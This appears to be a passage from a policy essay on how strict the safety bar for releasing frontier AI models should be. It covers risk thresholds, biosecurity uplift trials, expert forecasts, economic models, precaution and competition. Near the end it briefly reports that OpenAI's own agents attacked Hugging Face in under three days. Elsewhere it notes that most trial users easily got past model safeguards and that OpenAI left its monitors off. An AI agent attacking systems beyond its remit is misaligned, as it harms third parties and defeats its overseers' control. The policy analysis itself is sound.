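Computer security specialists often publish the flaws they find, usually after warning the company responsible. The company writes a fix, and most users install it within weeks. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) warns that AI researchers can't assume this openness will work as well for them. Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have discovered the information themselves, and whether defenders can find an adequate fix and get it to everyone who needs it.

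Some dangers have no such fix. A new virus may have no vaccine or cure, and no software update can stop people from falling for a convincing fake. Shevlane and Dafoe considered only misuse, so research that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

The distinction between software and biological risks has held up well. Project Glasswing followed the software tradition, in which a delay of a few months can be enough to repair flaws. That delay would not be enough for a model that could help someone make a virus more contagious. The software comparison is therefore much more useful for judging hacking risks than biological ones, even when the same model poses both.

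### The reference-class problem

Anything can belong to many groups, and how people judge it may depend on which group they compare it with. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. RAND observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify proposals for governing it. Many analogies are possible. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on experts from eight fields, including aviation, banking, nuclear energy and genome editing.

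An open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro looks badly under-regulated next to a gene drive but ordinary next to software. Target Malaria needed several approvals to release mosquitoes that had no gene drive, while the model's developer, Moonshot, apparently needed none to publish weights that it can never recall. But software developers also publish web browsers, operating systems and even penetration-testing tools without asking a regulator first.

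Writers who compare AI with biotechnology draw different lessons from it. Yusoff treats gene technology law as a model for AI, while *Genetically Modified Organisms* calls engineered crops "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance" and points out that most scientists consider them safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that analogies can be useful even when the technologies differ. For example, early plans for international control of atomic energy failed, but they made ambitious proposals for AI easier to imagine.

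It is better to compare particular properties than whole technologies. According to Charo, American regulators do something like this when they decide whether a product needs approval before sale. New drugs need approval because they are unfamiliar and can cause serious injury. Most foods made from familiar ingredients can be sold without it, and the FDA intervenes if a problem appears. By that standard, a hosted model that can do little more than its predecessors resembles a familiar food, while an open-weight model with a new ability to help make pathogens is much closer to a gene drive. The difficult cases are models that are familiar in almost every way but have one dangerous new ability, which the developer may discover only by testing them.

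## How the bar should move as possible harm grows

A dangerous new ability might let someone disable a single company's computers, or it might let someone start a pandemic. A safety bar that suits the first case would be far too low for the second. Industrial safety has a simple rule for how far the bar should rise.

The expected harm of an accident is the number of deaths it would cause, *H*, multiplied by its chance of happening in a year, *p*. If a society will tolerate no more than *L* expected deaths a year, the highest chance it can accept is:

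*p* = *L* / *H*

An accident that would kill ten times as many people must therefore be ten times less likely.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. For 50 deaths, that limit equals 0.01 expected deaths a year. For an accident that could kill a million people, keeping the same 0.01 would mean a chance of no more than 1 in 100 million a year.

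The British regulator had single industrial sites in mind and never extended its criterion that far. Some regulators would also object that one accident killing 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, because it can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community. The Netherlands has used a steeper guideline for sites with dangerous chemicals, under which ten times the deaths requires a hundredth of the chance. Both rules can start from the British figure:

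| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance, proportional rule | Highest yearly chance, steeper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

### Adding the benefits

Neither rule includes the possible benefits of a release. Suppose a new model would save *B* lives a year, perhaps through better medical research. On average, the release then saves more lives than it loses as long as *p* is below *B* / *H*. If the model saves 1,000 lives a year and might enable a disaster that kills a million, the highest acceptable chance of that disaster is 1 in 1,000. That is 100,000 times the limit without benefits, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about the release if they estimate its benefits differently.

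The benefits should include only what the release adds. If doctors could save 900 of those 1,000 people with an existing model, the acceptable chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Most of the benefits may not depend on the dangerous ability. Suppose a filter that blocks answers about viruses hinders some medical researchers, and 10 of the 1,000 people die as a result. Leaving the filter off is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of disaster.

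The same arithmetic applies to delay. Delaying release for a three-month safety check on this model would lead to about 250 deaths. The check is worth doing if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 1 in 4,000, which is possible only if the chance was at least that high to begin with.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

Nobody can confirm that the chance of a disaster is as low as 1 in 100 million a year by waiting to see whether one happens. By the same statistics that apply to laboratory accidents, it would take about 300 million years of use without a disaster to be 95% confident. Testers can run a model millions of times, but this measures how often it gives a dangerous answer, not how often such an answer leads to an epidemic. That also depends on how many people try to cause one, whether they can get materials and use them properly, and whether the police catch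 them first.

Developers therefore mostly rely on capability thresholds, under which a model needs stronger safeguards once it has a particular dangerous ability. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and OpenAI's "High" level both work this way. A risk threshold, by contrast, limits the harm directly. An example would be a rule that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

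In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but thought risk was too hard to measure reliably. They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and base most release decisions on capabilities. They also thought that regulators, rather than companies, should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable.

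Their compromise still requires someone to judge how much danger a given ability adds, but a company can make that judgement calmly in advance instead of a week before a launch. However, a capability threshold can become outdated when the rest of the world changes. For example, if every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers, the same ability would be less dangerous, and the threshold could safely be higher.

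### Tests of knowledge and tests in the laboratory

A capability threshold is useful only if models that cross it are more dangerous. Researchers have examined this most closely in biology, where AI does far better on written tests than it has so far at helping people in a laboratory.

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% by May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts' score is low partly because an answer counts only if it picks out every correct statement in a list.

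*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use that knowledge. The study gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models. On the virology test, the internet group scored 5% and the AI group scored 28%, higher than the experts. Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The models usually did better alone than with a novice's help, and about 90% of the people using them reported no difficulty getting past their safeguards.

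The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half the volunteers, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

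Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%) and generally got further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

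So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but they may still have helped somewhat.

Other trials have measured how well people plan an attack, which is cheaper and safer to study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 15 teams that found no significant benefit from AI. In Anthropic's own 2025 trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. That result helps explain why Anthropic gave the model stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that people could carry out their plans.

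### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Sceptics think the laboratory results are the ones that matter. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that a weapon requires many steps, including getting materials, growing the organism, keeping it stable and spreading it. A plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. AI helps most with planning, while the later steps depend on equipment and practical skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that people learn these skills from a mentor in a laboratory, and that reading cannot replace this. The volunteers in the 2025 trial seem to have agreed, since both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

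The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks gives the sceptics some support, since the Japanese cult had money, laboratories and a trained virologist. But Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that the cult seems to have failed partly because its scientists misunderstood what they were making and could not correct their mistakes, and that an AI assistant might have helped with both. Sandbrink also distinguishes chatbots, which mainly let more people do what experts already can, from AI tools for designing proteins and genes, which could help experts make something worse than any natural disease. A lack of hands-on skill would be much less of an obstacle for these experts.

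Improvements at each step also compound in the seven-step calculation. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 70%, the whole plan would succeed about 8% of the time, ten times as often as before. The 2025 trial showed little sign of this compounding. An improvement of 1.4 times on each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the number of people who completed all three, but Hong and colleagues' best estimate for the full sequence was only 1.3 times. The tasks were probably not independent, because a careful person tends to do better than a careless one at all of them.

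The volunteers' own notebooks pose a more serious challenge to the sceptics. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces. Many had also requested several others, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI, so poor manual skill was not the only problem.

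That 41% may be too high, since people who spotted bad advice were probably also more careful in the lab. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the sceptics' case, because AI developers can fix bad advice far more easily than they can improve someone's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the volunteers, so repeating the trial with current models could produce quite different results.

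Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. A small group of biology graduates might already have the laboratory skills that the volunteers lacked, and no large trial has tested how much AI would help such a group.

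People who doubt that AI is the right thing to regulate have a better argument than the one about skill. In an early 2024 essay, Hyperdimensional argued that governments can control laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA much more easily than software, and that such controls also work against criminals who would ignore AI rules. This is a strong case for screening DNA orders whatever happens with AI, but it supports a lower bar for models only once the screening is in place and hard to evade.

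### Trials that finish too late

While models still did worse than experts, written tests were a cheap way to rule out the danger. They can no longer rule it out, as Anthropic found with its own thresholds. In a METR essay (2026), one of the researchers behind the 2025 trial concludes that developers also need laboratory trials. But companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four frontier models came out while that trial was running. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one expert noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had tested AI models from 2022.

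METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to interpret the quicker tests done for each release. The 2025 trial cost a modest $1.9 million. If a trial found that a model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could tighten the safeguards. METR acknowledges that this works only for releases that a company can reverse. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before release, so the bar should require earlier testing as well as stronger evidence.

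Some developers have started to run small trials before release. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Some used its new model, Beam, and others used the open Chinese model Kimi K3. This comparison directly tests marginal risk, but Reflection acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistically significant results and included no laboratory work. The trial also couldn't show whether both models were dangerous, because nobody worked without AI.

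### From expert forecasts to expected deaths

With so little direct evidence, the expected-harm rule has to rely on expert judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 people who had done well in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change it. The last two columns below convert the experts' median answers into expected deaths:

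| Situation the experts considered | Chance in the year | Expected deaths if the epidemic kills 100,000 | Expected deaths if it kills 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular AI ability assumed | 0.3% | 300 | 3,000 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the virology test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 12,500 |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 4,000 |

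In the second row, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance. The British criterion, extended in proportion, would allow 1 in 10 million for an epidemic of this size, so the added risk is 120,000 times the limit. With strong safeguards, the added risk falls to 0.1 percentage points, which is still 10,000 times the limit. The comparison is harsh, because the criterion is for one industrial site and the survey covers all AI. But even if each of 20 frontier models had its own limit, the risk remaining with safeguards would be 500 times the combined limits.

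Whether AI's benefits outweigh the deaths it adds depends on how many people the epidemic kills. If it kills 100,000, AI adds 1,200 expected deaths a year, and better medicine could plausibly save more people than that. If it kills 20 million, as a severe flu pandemic might, AI adds 240,000 expected deaths a year, and it is much harder to argue that the benefits are greater. The safeguards seem worthwhile in both cases. At the lower death toll, they prevent 850 of the 950 deaths that AI adds in the influenza scenario, and people could still use the models for almost everything else.

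These figures are rough, and the experts' answers are inconsistent. They gave a higher chance of an epidemic if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, although the second would be far more alarming. The safeguards they considered also included a legal duty to screen DNA orders and customers, and a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private. Developers now publish models only months behind the frontier, so the full reduction may not be available.

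Most of the experts had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, around the time of the survey. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median estimate of its probability was still 0.3%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. The respondents had expected 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial to complete the three main tasks. After they learned that only 5% had, their median estimate fell to 0.2%.

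The forecasters also said that their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would thus roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. Regulators could agree in advance that such a trial result would trigger stricter rules, and it would be more useful to them than a score on a written test.

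### Two economic models

Economists have tried to balance the benefits of AI against a chance of losing everything. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford imagines that AI makes the economy grow at a rate *g*, but that each year of using it brings a chance *δ* of human extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as:

*v* < *g* / *δ*

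Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, *g* / *δ* is 10, which is above 6, so society should go ahead. At a 2% chance, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start.

As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises and society eventually stops using AI. When it stops depends on how fast *v* rises. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, the best choice in the model is to use AI for 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one in three chance that they don't. If the benefits of wealth level off more quickly, as many economists assume, society should stop after less than five years, with a risk of about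 4%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher incomes do, because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer. Someone who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept almost a 50% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the years they had left. A society that also cared about people born later would accept far less risk. The basic model also treats the danger as fixed and known, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a safety check.

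Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT drop the assumption that the danger is known. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), they consider a technology that may or may not be able to cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster arrives at an average rate of *λ* a year, and some industries that have adopted the technology can't go back. Each year without a disaster is a little more reassuring. If people start out believing with probability *μ* that a disaster is possible, then after *t* safe years the probability is:

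*μ*e^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ* + *μ*e^(−*λt*))

If a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause disasters at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without a disaster reduce the chance that it is dangerous to about 8%. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, beginning in industries where a disaster would do the least damage. Companies left to themselves move too fast because they don't pay for all the harm. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because it matters more to find out first whether it is safe.

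This result assumes that some industries could not switch back after a disaster. If all of them could, there would be much less reason to wait. It also assumes that each safe year is evidence that the technology is safe, and in the basic model that evidence is equally strong however few companies use the technology. If some dangers appear only once millions of people have an AI system, society learns less from a slow rollout than the formula implies. AI also changes faster than the basic model allows. Ten safe years with one technology would be reassuring, but an AI developer that releases a more capable system every few months may be starting again near 20% each time.

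## Arguments for and against a higher bar for AI

In their models, the economists weigh the chance of a disaster against a technology's benefits. The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors reject this approach when the disaster would be irreversible. They made this argument against genetically engineered crops, but it could equally support a very high bar for AI.

### The ruin argument

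In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) define ruin as a loss nobody can recover from, such as human extinction. Their argument has three premises. If people keep taking a small chance of ruin, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. No finite benefit can make up for an infinite loss. People can't learn of the danger from experience in time, because the first clear evidence would come only when ruin occurred. They conclude that anyone who proposes an act that might cause ruin must first show, with near certainty, that it is safe.

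The first premise is that small risks accumulate. If an act has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending everything, repeating it about 7,000 times brings the total chance to 50%, even though each repetition looks reasonable on its own.

Taleb and colleagues would require near-certain proof of safety only where harm can spread through a whole system and a single event can outweigh all the others combined. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because its accidents are local and well studied, but include engineered crops because pollen spreads and almost everyone eats maize. By the same test, an AI model that could help someone make a contagious virus would need such proof, while one that gives bad legal advice would not.

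Engineered crops have been on the market for about 30 years without a disaster. Taleb and colleagues consider such a record worthless as evidence against ruin, and statistically they are nearly right, since 30 safe years can only rule out a yearly chance above about 10%. But their case that crops could cause ruin relied on a claim about how the harm would spread. That claim now looks weak, because maize barely survives unless farmers plant it and the National Academies found no sign of widespread illness. The crop record leaves the logic of the argument intact, but it is a good reason to distrust confident lists of which technologies could cause ruin. Anyone who uses the argument against AI should therefore explain how the harm would spread. The explanation is fairly easy to give for an engineered pandemic, but much more disputed for a model that escapes human control.

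The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strongest forms of precaution are "literally paralyzing", because doing nothing is also risky. If a better AI model might help stop a pandemic that would otherwise destroy civilization, withholding the model also risks ruin. Both choices then risk infinite harm, so people must again compare probabilities to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues reply that life has survived billions of years of natural variation, so people can treat natural risks of ruin as practically zero. This argument applies to asteroids but not to viruses that other people might engineer.

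A repeated risk also doesn't make ruin inevitable if it shrinks fast enough. If the chance of ruin starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and halves every year, the total chance over all future years stays below 1 in 5,000. AI developers could argue that their total risk is limited in a similar way if their safeguards improved faster than their models became dangerous, but they would have to show that this was happening.

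### Precaution for catastrophes only

Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, supports a narrower principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed special precautions against the worst outcomes, partly because people underestimate the expected losses from a catastrophe. He returned to the idea in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which discusses AI.

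He starts from a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks regulators have the strongest reason to follow it under three conditions: nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, and choosing the safer option doesn't give up much. To see why the last condition matters, suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first, but that makes sense only if the one-point difference between the worst outcomes matters more than the five-point difference between the best ones.

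An outright ban on advanced AI would fail the last condition because it would sacrifice what Sunstein calls "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". A filter that blocks answers about making viruses more contagious sacrifices far less. Sunstein's principle therefore supports a high bar for a model's most dangerous abilities much more strongly than it supports holding back the whole model.

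Critics can reply that regulators are rarely so ignorant, and Sunstein agrees. Experts have made rough numerical estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic. Regulators may also be too frightened to judge well. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the possibility that a regulator or insurer will dramatically overestimate a catastrophe and therefore delay AI.

Sunstein argues that a range of estimates can be enough to justify a rule. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and would prevent between $150 million and $5 billion of damage, a regulator can adopt it without knowing which figure is right. But the range for AI disasters usually starts at zero, since the disaster may never happen. In those cases Sunstein relies on judgement, and considers strong protection reasonable when catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

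### No agreed science of AI safety

Another argument for a higher bar is that nobody knows how to show that an AI model is safe. Unlike drug reviewers, AI developers don't know where to look for most harms, so they should have to leave a wider margin for error.

Some people building the models share the concern. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A Google DeepMind researcher said that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters (quoted by thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A former safety lead at OpenAI wants releases to have "layers of redundancy", like nuclear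 power plants (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

One objection to a higher bar is that regulators don't yet have the science to apply it. Nuclear engineers know how reactors fail, so they know what the backup systems must do. If no test can show that an AI model is safe, requiring proof of safety would either block every release or make the test a formality.

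Feakins and colleagues point to a principle in British safety law that regulators can apply without knowing the total risk. Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that a company must take every available precaution unless the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. OpenAI would probably have failed this test in July, when it left its monitors off.

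But a company could take every practicable precaution and still release something very dangerous if none of the precautions worked well. That is why Britain's workplace regulator also treats some risks as intolerable whatever the company has done. An AI regulator would need a similar upper limit, and setting one would again raise the problem of how to measure the risk.

### Competition that rewards releasing first

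On July 28, 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of that automation, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

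Competition between AI companies is another argument for a higher bar. The company that releases first wins customers and investors, while everyone shares the harm if something goes wrong. If one company waits alone, it loses business and its rivals release anyway. Companies therefore release sooner than any of them would like, and only a rule that binds them all can stop this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

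*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two companies in which a disaster would hurt both equally, whichever of them released the dangerous product. If each expects the other to release, it faces the same possible disaster whether it goes first or second, so fear of disaster gives neither a reason to wait. In the model, greater danger widens the range of cases in which companies rush out a product that does more harm than good, instead of slowing the race.

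In practice, a company's caution can reduce the danger. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The model describes the pressure on companies better than it predicts their behavior.

Seed and drug companies compete too, but the law makes all of them wait for approval, so a careful company doesn't lose its market to a careless one. AI companies could try to reach a similar agreement among themselves, as lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, a problem that one OpenAI signatory of the July statement mentioned and that a legal requirement would avoid.

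One good objection is that the signatories mostly worried about research inside companies, which a check before public release wouldn't slow. If the check were strict enough, companies might keep their best models for internal use. Competition is therefore a better argument for an earlier check than for a stricter one at release. Another good objection is that the signatories work for companies that could benefit from rules that keep out new competitors, and they were a small minority of employees. By one count that thezvi reproduces, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

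Their self-interest doesn't make them wrong about the pressure they face, though. Some critics thought they had said too little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that if experts disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately.

### Consent

A company should expose people to a serious risk only with their agreement, or at least the approval of an authority that answers to them. A frontier model may endanger people who never use it, yet most governments have never required companies to get approval before releasing one. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams objects that the public bears the risk of catastrophe "without ever having been asked" and proposes a federal license as the remedy.

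In recent polls, large majorities of Americans supported safety requirements for AI. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 76% of adults wanted AI companies to have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that in June 2026, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. A later Quinnipiac University poll, covered in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), found that 86% favored independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

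Polls also suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of adults said slowing it would be good and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In an October poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

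Most people don't want to stop AI altogether. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, likely voters given a choice between required safeguards and a ban on more powerful systems preferred safeguards by 66% to 21%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% of respondents thought it important to keep competing with China.

A poll is a weak substitute for consent, because people can answer without knowing much about the risk. In the Verasight survey, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute over Anthropic's model to say whether they trusted the company or the government to judge its safety. Using AI may not help, because it seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. People who use a chatbot also accept, at most, the risk to themselves,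 and can't accept the risk of a pandemic on their neighbors' behalf.

A stricter version of the argument would require everyone's agreement, which would stop almost any new technology, including a gene drive that could save hundreds of thousands of people from malaria. The usual solution is to let elected governments decide. That works reasonably well for a crop grown in one country, but a published AI model reaches people in Burkina Faso the same day, and the US Congress can't consent for them.

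The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a 2025 statement in which more than 50,000 signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". They did not say how to measure either condition. A legislative vote is a cruder test than public buy-in, but everyone can see whether it has passed.

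### Benefits lost to delay

The simplest argument against a higher bar is that AI will do a great deal of good, most new models cause no disaster, and every delay postpones that good. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that America can win the AI race only if businesses throughout the economy adopt frontier AI quickly.

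A supporter of the higher bar can answer that a short review does little harm, since a business that gets a better model a month late still gets it. But a delayed treatment does not help people who die before it arrives. That loss is worth accepting only if the review has a realistic chance of preventing something worse.

The more serious worry is that short reviews become long ones. Lindow waited about five years to spray his ice-minus bacteria. If AI reviews took that long, the lost benefits could easily exceed the harm prevented. This risk strongly supports setting deadlines, but it is only a weak objection to a review that ends after 30 days.

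### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a broader objection. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a powerful technology that will change society about as gradually as earlier ones did. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades because businesses and governments need time to reorganize around a new tool. Society would therefore have time to adapt. He and Kapoor would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, than restrict who can have powerful models.

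People who favor resilience over restrictions on AI have two main reasons. The first is that a restriction depends on a single barrier, which fails once a model leaks or a rival builds one, while resilience spreads protection across software repairs, DNA screening and hospitals ready for an epidemic. The second is about government power. According to Stephen Downes's summary, the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* finds three faults in drastic intervention: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, limits the freedom of people who wouldn't directly cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government.

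The argument about responsibility applies well to a chatbot that a criminal misuses, but badly to the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's own agents did the damage while OpenAI was running them.

Critics also dispute the prediction of gradual change. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Even if the economy changes slowly, with factories perhaps taking 20 years to reorganize around AI, a disaster could still happen suddenly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than three days.

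Resilience also requires many more people to act than a restriction does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and blame slow, clumsy government for the lack of investment so far. They warn that policymakers who don't invest may be forced into measures that cost more and work less well. Most of the protection doesn't exist yet, which weakens resilience as an alternative to a higher bar today. A restriction can provide time to build it, as Project Glasswing did for software. Once a defense works, the bar for the danger it covers can be lowered.

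### Foreign models and sudden jumps

A national safety bar doesn't bind developers in other countries. The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and most have open weights. A 2026 editorial in The Economist, republished by Mint, therefore concludes that a permanent block on powerful models can't work. It says American restrictions would likely gain a few months, or a year at most. Even if the United States banned Chinese models, their developers would still have an enormous market at home.

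A national bar achieves less when foreign models are only a few months behind, though those months can still matter. Suppose releasing an American model would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster, and an equally capable foreign model will appear in four months anyway. Blocking the American model would avoid four months of added risk, or about 1 in 3,000. But if the foreign model is an adequate substitute for attackers, it is probably a good one for doctors and programmers too, so they would lose only about four months of benefits. Foreign models therefore make a national bar less important, but they don't make it clearly wrong.

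If a foreign model has weaker safeguards, a long American delay could push ordinary users toward a more dangerous product, which would be worse than having no bar. This risk is a good reason to keep reviews short and to seek an agreement with China, but a poor reason for an American company to publish dangerous weights first.

The Economist also argues that holding models back makes their eventual release more disruptive, because societies adapt best to small, regular improvements. If regulators held back several generations of models and then allowed their release all together, people would face all the changes at once, and anyone with early access would have gained great power in the meantime.

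Whether a delay makes the jumps between public releases larger depends on the kind of delay. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and each one waits three months for approval. After the first wait, the public still gets a new model every three months, and no jump is larger than before. But if officials block everything for a year and then approve the newest model, the public jumps four generations at once. So this is a good argument against indefinite blocks like the one the White House briefly imposed on Fable, but it barely applies to a review of fixed length. The Economist itself supports an evaluation period and a staggered release. It wants elected leaders to decide how much risk to accept and technical bodies to do the testing.

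### Power in the hands of regulators and large companies

Whoever decides which models may be released gains power over a technology that nearly every business may need. Ball calls licensing "too deep a concentration of power" over something so fundamental. He doubts that one agency could understand all of AI's risks, and expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure the agency.

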